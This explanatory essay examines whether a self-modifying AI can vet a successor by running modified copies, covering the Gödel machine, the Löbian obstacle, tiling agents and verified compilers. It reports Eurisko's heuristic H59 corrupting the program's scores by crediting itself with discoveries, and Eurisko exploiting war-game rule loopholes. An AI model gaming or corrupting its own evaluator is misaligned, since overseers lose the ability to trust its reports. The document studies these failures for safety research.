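# Can an AI system safely vet its own successor by running and observing modified copies?

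## An AI that must decide whether to adopt a changed version of itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can alter its own code, its learned parameters or its learning procedure, or build a program to replace it. Researchers have worked on such systems since at least the 1970s. They are attractive because each improvement may help the system find the next one, but mistakes may also carry over into later versions. Designers have proposed very different safeguards. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working coding agent, produces modified copies of itself, runs them on test problems and keeps those that do well. Because proofs are hard to get and copies are easy to run, it is important to know how far running copies can substitute for a proof.

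The *incumbent* is the version of the AI now running. When someone, perhaps the incumbent itself, proposes a change, the incumbent can apply it to a duplicate, the *modified copy*, and observe how the copy runs while its own code stays the same. The incumbent then adopts or refuses the change. If it adopts the change, the changed version replaces it as the *successor*.

If the incumbent rejects a good change, it loses the improvement but can reconsider the proposal later. If it adopts a bad one, the loss may be much larger, because the successor also takes over deciding on the next change, and the incumbent may no longer be around to recognize the mistake.

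### What running copies offers

A person considering a drug that would alter their mind can't test it on a copy of themselves. The evidence has to come from other people, who differ from the patient and from one another, so investigators need large groups to average out those differences. An AI system is in a much better position because it can save its complete state, duplicate it, apply the change to one duplicate and give both the same inputs. If it also fixes the clock and the random numbers, any difference in output comes from the change. If a trial goes badly, it can restore the saved state and start again with no trace of the earlier attempt. It can also run thousands of copies at once, each on a different problem.

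Resetting the machine after a run does not undo the copy's effects outside it, such as an email the copy sent. Testers therefore use a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the copy's actions have no outside effect. Repeating a run a thousand times with the same input and everything else fixed provides no more information than running it once. Above all, no number of runs can show how the copy would behave on inputs nobody tried.

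Five terms make this more exact.

- A *safety property* is a stated condition on behaviour that the successor must meet on every input. Example: the successor never deletes a file outside its own working folder.
- A *sound check* never approves a successor that violates the safety property. Example: a check that refuses every change is sound, though useless.
- A *complete check* approves every successor that meets the safety property. Example: a check that approves every change is complete, and just as useless.
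- *Coverage* is the share of relevant inputs and situations that the tests exercise. Example: a routine accepts the codes 000 to 999 and testers try 200 of them, so coverage is 20 per cent.
- The *evaluator* is the code, model or person that scores modified copies. Example: a script that gives the copy 500 programming exercises and counts the correct answers.

Suppose a tester rejects a change only when it sees the modified copy violate the safety property. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, this check is complete, meaning it never rejects a safe successor, because a successor that behaves well on every input also behaves well on the tested ones. It is sound, meaning it never accepts an unsafe successor, only if the tests cover every input. Requiring a proof of safety instead is sound if the proof system is, but incomplete, because the incumbent cannot find proofs for some safe changes.

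Nearly any program of interest has too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that sorts ten 32-bit numbers, for example, has 2³²⁰ possible input lists, about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A tester who tried a billion lists a second for the age of the universe would reach fewer than one in 10⁶⁹ of them. Test evidence therefore depends on an argument that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. That argument is usually good for sorting, but it can fail for a routine that finds the middle of a list by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, that sum overflows once the list has more than about a billion entries, and a million trials on lists of everyday length would not reveal the error.

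### Three changes

How much a test can establish depends on what the change is supposed to do. Three examples will serve from here on.

The *sorting change* replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one. For a list of a million entries, bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring entries until none are out of order, needs up to 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, needs about 20 million. Only the speed should change, so the incumbent's output gives the tester a ready-made *oracle*, which is a means of judging whether an observed output is right.

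Even so, a change meant to preserve behaviour can go wrong. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes an early program of that name that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could inspect and rewrite both them and parts of its own code. One heuristic was to replace a function with a faster one wherever the faster one could *often* do the same job. In the programming language Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory. Anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, but two separate structures with the same contents pass only EQUAL. Eurisko tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, which cannot change any answer, and EQUAL ran faster (a small bug in the Lisp system had been slowing it down). Eurisko also went through its code replacing EQUAL with EQ outright. Most of those replacements were bugs, because the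 heuristic required only that the faster function often do the same job, not that it always do so.

The *planner change* installs a better planner, which should behave differently from the incumbent, so the incumbent's plans can't be the standard for judging it. Someone has to judge which plan is better, and the better plan may look worse. Lenat set Eurisko to design fleets for a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Most human entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons. Experienced players jeered at it, but it won. However, the evaluator was a simulation of the game, and a good part of what Eurisko found was loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships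 that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The evaluator counted this as an improvement, though it was no use as naval design. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the evaluator measured the right thing for him. It would have been the wrong evaluator for someone designing a real navy, even though the scores would have been just as high.

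The *judge change* edits the code that represents the system's goals or decides on later changes. If this code breaks, the system may lose the ability to detect that anything is wrong, including with the code itself, whereas it can still detect that its lists are out of order if the sorting routine breaks.

### The exchange over zero-shot reasoning

In a 2018 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, participants discussed whether an AI could handle such changes by trial. It began with an essay arguing that an AI which improves itself many times over needs *zero-shot reasoning*, the ability to get a new and complicated piece of reasoning right at the first attempt, with good grounds for confidence. Mathematicians can already do this with proofs that a computer can check, and the essayist wanted something comparable for plans in the real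 world. Thinking very hard and finding no flaw would not be enough, because the flaws that matter lie in the thinker's blind spots. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, all of which must work, and the planner gives each a 99.9 per cent chance. The plan then seems 98 per cent likely to succeed. If three of the parts really have an 80 per cent chance, the true figure is about 50 per cent. With 100 parts and the same proportion of bad estimates, it is about 3 per cent.

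This arithmetic assumes that nobody gets a second attempt at a part that fails, as the essayist acknowledged. Shah (2018) disagreed with the essay on this point in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, a weekly digest of AI safety research, arguing that an AI could generally make a change carefully and evaluate it afterwards, without a formal proof. Shah thought the essay's worry would be justified if a powerful AI explicitly maximised a numerical measure of value and changes were likely to shift that measure in a random direction. But Shah expected that a faulty component would make the system work less well while leaving it competent enough to notice and undo the damage. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that learned to play the video game Dota well despite a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25. Shah acknowledged that the approach would fail badly if a change altered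 behaviour drastically.

Another participant was not reassured by the example, and suggested that some of these systems may work only because two errors cancel, such as a learning rule that pushes the wrong way and a goal with its sign reversed. Correcting only one would make the system worse. Shah answered that anyone who did this would notice immediately, and would either find the other error or put the first back. That seems right for such a large error, provided it doesn't affect whoever has to notice it.

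In the second objection, the participant drops that proviso and asks about changes to how the system makes or evaluates changes. In this account, Eurisko gave itself a kind of cancer, and its programmer had to notice that it had died and restart it. Shah agreed that self-modification calls for extra care and proposed making a copy with the modification and testing it on problems where one would expect the modification to help or harm. An AI would find such experiments much easier than a human would. Shah thought researchers would not need to write this procedure into the system. A protocol fixed in advance would either be too lax and let harmful changes through (unsound, in the terms above) or be so strict that the system never changes (hopelessly incomplete). But an AI able to reason about its own construction would see that a change might compromise its ability to fix later problems, and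 would first try the change on a copy in a sandbox.

Both sides saw this last expectation as a crux. The sceptic doubted that a general reasoner would realise, by the time it could modify itself, how much theory the job requires. It might think a change affects only its actions, and miss that the change also removes the later dissatisfaction that would have led it to make a repair. Or each change might seem worth its small risk, even though repeatedly accepting such risks leads to disaster. If each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad outcome, an AI that makes a thousand independent changes has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Shah replied that this assumes the AI is much less intelligent than a person, who could surely make a better human if given a reasonably well-understood tool for modifying humans and allowed to test changes before committing to them. The sceptic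 thought this depended a lot on the tool. Nobody can foresee what a tool for rewriting cells one by one will do. A dial marked "intelligence" would be more predictable, but even then the genes that raise intelligence might also raise the risk of brain cancer.

Eurisko provides better evidence than either side drew from it, though that evidence is mixed. Lenat reports one case that went as Shah would expect. Eurisko tried to generalise one of its heuristics by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko detected the mistake, deleted the new version, and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. It permanently kept one of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in such conditions.

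Faults that affected the evaluator were harder to catch. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so good, so they watched it closely. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's scores did not reveal this because H59 had corrupted them. Safeguards written as ordinary code would not have helped either, because the heuristics had access to all of that code. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify. This was an early *protected evaluator*, one that the system being changed cannot read, edit or bypass, though it may have met only the editing part of that definition. Under another heuristic, all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted.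 By luck, Eurisko chose that heuristic as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem. Lenat also reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time and removed heuristics that looked invalid, so Eurisko's record reflects his judgment as well as the program's own evaluations.

None of this quite refutes Shah, who had recommended two procedures that differ in an important way when the change is to the judge itself. One is to make the change and evaluate it afterwards. Eurisko worked roughly like that, altering its heuristics in the running program, but a judge that has already changed can't be relied on to assess the change. The other is to test a modified copy first, while the incumbent's judge is still intact and can score the copy from outside. That score must not come from the copy's own judge. If the incumbent had run H59 in a copy and then read off the worth that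 the copy assigned to H59, the answer would still have been 999.

Even with the evaluator safely outside the copy, the incumbent must decide what to test. A copy that judges proposed changes badly may still sort lists and make plans well. The fault appears only when the copy evaluates a proposed change, so the incumbent must give it a set of good and bad proposals and compare its verdicts with the right ones. Good coverage is harder to achieve here because each proposal is itself a program, with its own range of inputs on which it might fail. Lenat encountered a mild form of this problem. Testing a heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because a single test might require creating and testing a dozen concepts. The incumbent also cannot test the copy on the proposals that matter most, because later successors have yet to devise them.

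## What a proof of safety would give, and why a self-referring agent struggles to find one

Unlike a test, a proof can cover proposals that nobody has devised yet. It can use the copy's code to establish something about every proposal, just as a geometer proves something about all triangles without drawing them all. If the incumbent could prove that the successor meets the safety property on every input, including later proposals, it would not have to rely on tests covering enough cases. To find such a proof, it would first have to write down the safety property, its own code and the relevant facts about the world in a formal language.

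### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes in detail a machine that works this way. Its initial program has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a change to the program would be useful. The machine may change either part, including the proof searcher.

The searcher reasons from axioms about the machine and its world. Some describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, for example that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program calls for a jump. Others describe the machine's initial state, including the text of the program itself. A program can contain what it needs to print its own text, so this isn't circular. Further axioms specify how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, which inputs count as reward, and what resources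 each computation uses. The searcher also uses a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

Writing out all possible proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. The searcher instead runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that generate proofs. Their instructions can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but they cannot insert an invalid line. Each technique gets running time in proportion to a prior probability, which falls as the technique gets longer. The search then takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable technique would need alone. This constant is around 10²⁰ for a technique 20 instructions long, if each instruction is one of ten possibilities. The machine can rewrite the searcher to reduce the constant, but the original searcher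 must find the first such rewrite.

Another instruction lets a proof technique read part of the machine's memory and record what it finds as a theorem. Schmidhuber includes it partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. So even the Gödel machine uses some evidence from running code, though a run shows only what happened in that run.

To change itself, the machine needs a candidate replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than leaving the current program as it is. This statement is called the *target theorem*. If the machine finds a proof while there is still time to act on it, it switches to the replacement, which may overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version, in which the machine switches if the change provably makes things no worse.

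Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem answers the worry that taking the first improvement could mean missing a better one that the search would soon find. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already accounts for any better replacement found later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the current program therefore also rules out waiting as the better choice. The theorem assumes a consistent set of axioms and a utility function that can be written formally.

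The result is "global" only in a narrow sense. It compares the switch only with what this searcher would have found with its limited resources, and it measures utility by the machine's own axioms. The argument also needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences. A machine with a false axiom about its world may prove that a harmful change is useful. The target theorem concerns utility, so a safety property matters only as far as the utility function reflects it.

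Schmidhuber acknowledges that the check is incomplete. His more ambitious claim is that a proof of the target theorem covers all further self-modifications that the present one affects, which would settle even the change to the judge. But such a proof has to establish how the successor will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, and self-reference makes that hard to prove.

### The Löbian obstacle

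In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a simpler agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust, which may suggest a different action. It follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof, in a formal theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback. T is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and could be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of mathematics.

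A person can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. It either takes the fallback or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and everything T proves is true.

Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, which also uses T. The incumbent tries to repeat the person's argument:

1. By reading the successor's code, it proves that on every input the successor will either take its fallback or have a proof in T that its action is at least as good.
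2. It wants to conclude that the successor's action *is* at least as good.
3. To get there, it needs the principle that whatever T proves about such actions is true. But the incumbent reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.

The incumbent needs the principle because it must decide before the successor has found its proof. If the proof were already available, the incumbent could check it directly.

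The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why step 3 fails. He proved that, for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. His proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences in any theory that includes enough arithmetic.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because verifying a proof is a finite calculation.
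2. L together with "T proves L" gives φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ, and T is strong enough to establish this fact about itself.
3. By supposition, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and by step 1 it also proves that it proves L.
5. From these two, T proves φ.

The same reasoning applies to any φ, so if T proved the principle for every φ, it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the principle in general, and the incumbent cannot use this argument to approve the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

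Fallenstein and Soares point out that adding the principle to T as an axiom would let T prove every possible action at least as good as the successor's fallback, so the check would approve anything.

They also give an informal version, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed eventually but does not care when. It can press the button now or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting is fine, so it waits. Every later self does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. This reasoning needs no formal logic, only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. An agent that uses plain ZFC, without the added axiom, cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The obstacle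 therefore partly protects the agent, and a good solution must keep that protection.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces this obstacle and also a second form of it. The machine's target theorem compares making a change with staying the same. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might go on to "prove" anything and by luck adopt the best possible policy. So the machine cannot prove that any change is strictly better than staying the same.

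This is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's example of a target theorem that may be easy to prove, that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time it takes. For changes like that, the incumbent may only need to show that the successor will make the same choices sooner, without knowing whether the proofs behind those choices are right. The sorting change is of this kind, but the planner and judge changes are not.

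### Why the incumbent cannot just work out what the successor will do

If the incumbent knew each action the successor would take, it could evaluate those actions directly. The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that the incumbent cannot know this about a more capable successor. *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The incumbent must therefore reason about those actions in general terms.

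People already reason about agents whose actions they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. But they examined how it searched through possible games and came to a well-founded belief that it was trying to win, according to *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Another Arbital entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, adds that with a sufficiently intelligent program we may become less sure of the moves and more sure of the outcome. In a proof, the incumbent would similarly show that "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have proved that action safe", without naming any particular future action.

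An AI system cannot predict how a successor that plans better will solve a given problem. It can partly get around this by giving the problem to a modified copy and observing the plan it produces, but it must then judge a plan that it could not have found itself.

Fallenstein has argued that a long chain of successors makes general reasoning unavoidable. A designer can study the first AI in detail. But the first AI builds a second, and so on, and the designer cannot study the millionth, which a far more intelligent predecessor will have built on principles the designer does not understand. The designer has to argue instead that the millionth is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, having itself come from an AI that builds only safe successors. The first AI is not much better placed than the designer, so it must be able to argue in the same way. That requires it to trust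 the conclusions of successors without seeing their reasons, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. (Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing also appeals to long chains, over which small risks add up.)

Fallenstein was replying to a researcher with experience in program verification who thought the argument was too abstract. The researcher argued that nobody had produced a concrete system that runs into the obstacle, and that examples from program analysis suggested it could be avoided, since the incumbent can choose a successor that is easy to check. The researcher also thought that ordinary human reasoning probably isn't subject to the obstacle, so other forms of reasoning might avoid it too. Fallenstein agreed about ordinary human reasoning but doubted that it could give enough confidence for a very long series of changes. Fallenstein could describe toy agents that meet the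 obstacle, but not a realistic one, because nobody could yet write down a general AI of any kind.

Another participant imagined a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that would kill a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot may rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module would probably let the robot replace bubble sort with merge sort if it can show that the two routines give the same results. It is harder to see how the module could approve a replacement for itself.

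The critic was right that no one had shown the obstacle in a practical system, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because hardly anyone builds the kind of agent it applies to. The obstacle is a theorem about agents that act only on proofs in a fixed theory and want to approve others of the same kind. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations and test scores. MIRI also thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends the proof-based work as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors.

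### Ways round, and what they cost

The simplest way round uses a descending series of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An incumbent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. But after seven rewrites, as Fallenstein and Soares observe, the agent reaches T₀ and cannot justify another. Starting higher only postpones this. Even a starting level numbered by an infinite ordinal allows only finitely many steps down. Each successor must also use a weaker theory than its predecessor, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

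In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a series of theories that never runs out. An agent *tiles* if it can approve successors similar to itself, which can approve similar successors, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose T₀ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ includes the same principle about T₂, and so on without end. This fails because T₀ can show that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that whatever T₀ proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

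Their repair is to include the principle about Tₙ₊₁ in Tₙ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as ZF set theory (ZFC without the axiom of choice). If ZF is consistent, this condition holds for every n, so the series can continue indefinitely. T₀ can prove the condition for any particular n but not for all n at once, so the index-raising argument no longer works. However, T₀ now proves that the condition fails for *some* n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using T₀ would be certain of this, although mathematicians think it is false.

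A second construction adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. If k is above zero, anything provable in the theory is true with k − 1 in place of k. This lets the incumbent and the successor use the same theory, but if the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the incumbent can conclude only that it is safe for k − 1. Someone reasoning from outside the theory can see that k can be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what value an agent reasoning inside it should assume.

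Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove no falsehoods. Each proves that the next is right about statements of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check the condition for any given m. If the environment is computable, "up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a condition. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of total future reward in this form, provided that later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable, so that an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no observation up to a given time can refute it. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, extended a related tiling result to environments that can be described as causal networks with a specific structure.

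Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests a more modest goal, in which the second agent is forbidden to act and only proves theorems for the first. Weaver finds the problem much harder if the second agent may act. For a machine changing its own code, the restriction could mean limiting which parts it may rewrite. Eurisko's protected meta-level was a practical limit of this kind. Such a limit may leave plenty of room for better sorting routines and planners, but it rules out improvements to the protected code.

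### From proofs to probabilities

Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the difficulty extends to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models of agents in game theory and computer science use. Löb's argument needs only that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes whatever its logic proves. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, the usual further assumptions about knowledge or belief lead to a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

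Most recent work on tiling uses probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper's agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Some of its possible actions modify the agent itself by forcing a particular response to some other observation. The main theorem is that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the ordinary ones. Roughly, if forcing a later response would be useful, the agent expects to choose a response at least as good without being forced.

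The agent needs to know only what rule it will follow later, not what it will do, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But one assumption requires the agent to judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle. They also consider only self-modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation. The theorem concerns agents that see no reason to change, so it might help an incumbent keep its judge intact but would not help much in deciding whether to adopt a better planner.

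Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove every problem of self-reference either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system that did this to avoid the obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops the assumption about valuing later choices and instead allows an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. This is more realistic, but an average over many rounds may hide a few bad ones, and a single bad handover could do lasting damage.

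Few people work on this. In the 2024 post *Seeking collaborators*, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still pursuing it, and expected it to be a long time before the results could give practical advice. By then Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach, preferring to prove safety properties of the whole system rather than a safety condition for every action. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still describes the field's aim in terms of the original dilemma, as finding conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious.

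### What a proof leaves out

Even if the incumbent finds a proof that covers every input, the statement it proves may not match what the person who wrote it wanted. A proof based on the rules of Lenat's war game would have approved Eurisko's overcrewed ships, because they were an improvement under those rules. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that if an agent cannot specify exactly what it wants, it is hard to guarantee that its successor will help. This problem is smallest for the sorting change, because "the same output as before" is easy to write down. For the planner change, nobody has an exact definition of a better plan in the real world.

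The description of the world can also be wrong. The Gödel machine's environment axioms may allow for a wide range of possible worlds, but its theorems are not guaranteed to hold outside that range. Even a description of arithmetic can be wrong. The routine for finding the middle of a list is provably correct if numbers can be arbitrarily large, but the proof does not hold for 32-bit arithmetic.

Finally, the axioms describe hardware that always does what its specification requires. A faulty memory chip can change the successor's code after the incumbent has proved it safe. Demski and colleagues assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully. Fallenstein and Soares's model does include a chance that the agent's next step will not follow its program at all, and assigns a single value to that whole outcome. Demski's more recent paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having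 some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as Demski reports in *Understanding Trust project update*. But the incumbent cannot derive the size of that chance from axioms about ideal hardware. Running a copy has an advantage here, because the copy runs on a real machine, with whatever faults that machine has.

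## Proving one change at a time with translation validation and verified compilers

The sorting change needs a much smaller proof than the Gödel machine's target theorem does, because the incumbent can read both sorting routines and only has to show that they return the same lists. Engineers have long worked on proofs of this kind for compilers, which turn source code into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rewrites the code to make it faster, and a mistake in this step can silently change what the program does.

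One way to guard against this is to prove once that the compiler never changes the behaviour of any program it compiles. Another is to leave the compiler unproved and check each program it produces against the original. In a self-modifying AI, the part that proposes changes corresponds to the compiler.

### Proving the compiler correct once

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Leroy wrote most of CompCert in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

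CompCert's theorem applies to every source program that CompCert compiles without reporting an error and that never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. It guarantees that the source program and the compiled code either both finish or both run forever, and that they carry out the same input and output operations in the same order. It doesn't guarantee that CompCert will succeed in compiling any given program.

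The exception for undefined operations lets the compiler optimise more. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, so the compiled program keeps running when the original might have crashed.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy defined each language exactly and proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour. These separate proofs combine into one proof that the whole sequence preserves it.

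CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq to develop. Only 14 per cent of those lines define the compiler, while 76 per cent are proof. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*. On a small set of test programs, code compiled with CompCert ran only 12 per cent slower than code from the widely used GNU C compiler at its second optimisation level.

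Leroy lists what users must still trust: the definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parts (the parser, assembler and linker), the tools that turn the Coq text into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and thinks the definitions may be the most delicate item, because no proof can show that a formal definition of C matches what programmers mean by C. The proof seems to have worked for the parts it covered, since the wrong code that researchers later found with Csmith, a generator of random test programs, came from the unverified parts.

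A program that changes code can be proved correct only if it follows a fixed, understandable algorithm, and a language model doesn't. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) makes this point about models that translate programs from C into Rust, a language with better protection against memory errors. An AI whose changes come from a language model therefore has to check each change rather than the model.

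### Checking each output

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced *translation validation* in 1998. After each run of the compiler, a separate program called the validator tries to prove that the output correctly implements the source program. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, stresses that the validator must be fully automatic to be a practical alternative to verifying the compiler, because it has to produce a new proof for each run.

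The 1998 work covered a non-optimising compiler. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to the GNU C compiler without modifying it. The compiler can save its intermediate code after each of up to 13 passes, and Necula's validator compares each saved version with the one before. It treats two versions as equivalent if they make the same function calls and returns, with the same values and the same memory contents each time.

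The comparison depends on a *simulation relation*, which lists matching points in the two programs and the equations that must hold between their variables whenever both programs reach those points. In a simplified version of Necula's example, the old loop fills an array with g × i + 3. The new loop avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value v, and it reads g only once, into s.

```
Old version                  New version

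i ← 0                        i ← 0;  s ← g;  v ← 3
while i < n:                 while i < n:
    a[i] ← g × i + 3             a[i] ← v
    i ← i + 1                    v ← v + s
                                 i ← i + 1
```

The relation links the tops of the two loops. Whenever both programs are at these points, i, n, g and the array have the same values in both, s = g, and v = g × i + 3. The validator checks three things.

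1. The relation holds at the start, because i is 0, s is g and v is 3.
2. If it holds at the top of the loop, both programs make the same decision about whether to continue. If they continue, they write the same value to a[i]. The new v is then (g × i + 3) + g, which equals g × (i + 1) + 3, so the relation holds again for the next value of i.
3. If they stop, they leave the same array behind.

By induction the two versions agree for every n and every g, although nobody has run either of them.

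Suppose the optimiser mistakenly puts v ← v + s before a[i] ← v. To show that both programs write the same value, the validator would have to prove that v + s equals g × i + 3. Since v already equals g × i + 3, this is true only if g is 0. The validator can't prove that, so it rejects the change. With g = 2 and n = 3, the old loop writes 3, 5, 7 and the faulty one writes 5, 7, 9. A tester who tried only g = 0 would see no difference, however long the array was.

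In this example, s = g stays true throughout the loop only if writing to a[i] never changes g. Necula's validator assumes this because g and the array are separate variables. But C does not check array indexes, so a write past the end of the array could overwrite g. The old loop would then use the changed value, while the new one would keep using its saved copy. The compiler makes the same assumption (C gives such a program no defined meaning), so the validator can't catch an error that follows from it. If an AI writes both its changes and its validator, the validator could likewise miss errors that follow from any assumption the two share.

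In practice, Necula's validator has to find the relation itself. It first expresses the effect of each stretch of code as a formula, which removes differences in variable names and in the order of independent instructions. It then walks through both versions in parallel, uses rules of thumb to guess which branches correspond, and collects the equations that must hold. Finally, it tries to solve them with the kinds of algebraic rules the compiler uses.

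Necula ran the validator while compiling the GNU compiler, which has 5,909 functions, and the Linux kernel. On the compiler, the share of equations it failed to solve ranged from 0.01 per cent for instruction scheduling to 3.5 per cent for the pass that removes repeated calculations. Most of these failures were false alarms, where the code was right but the validator could not prove it. For some optimisations, about one function in ten raised a false alarm. Checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. On two programs known to trigger compiler bugs, the validator flagged both bugs, though it also raised three false alarms on one of the programs, which was 100 lines long.

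Compiler developers dislike false alarms because a person must investigate each one. An incumbent could keep its old code whenever validation fails. It would lose some speed, but no person would have to investigate.

### Verified validators and Alive2

A validator is a program too and may have bugs. Leroy's solution is to prove once that whenever the validator accepts a pair of programs, they behave alike. An unverified compiler with a verified validator then gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This saves work if the validator is simpler than the compiler.

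CompCert itself does this in one pass, which assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables in use at the same time must not share a register. Finding a good assignment is hard, and CompCert's method is hard to prove correct. Because a finished assignment is easy to check, Leroy left the search unproved and verified a small checker. If the check fails, compilation stops. The same division would suit an AI, which could use any method to find changes as long as a small verified program checked them.

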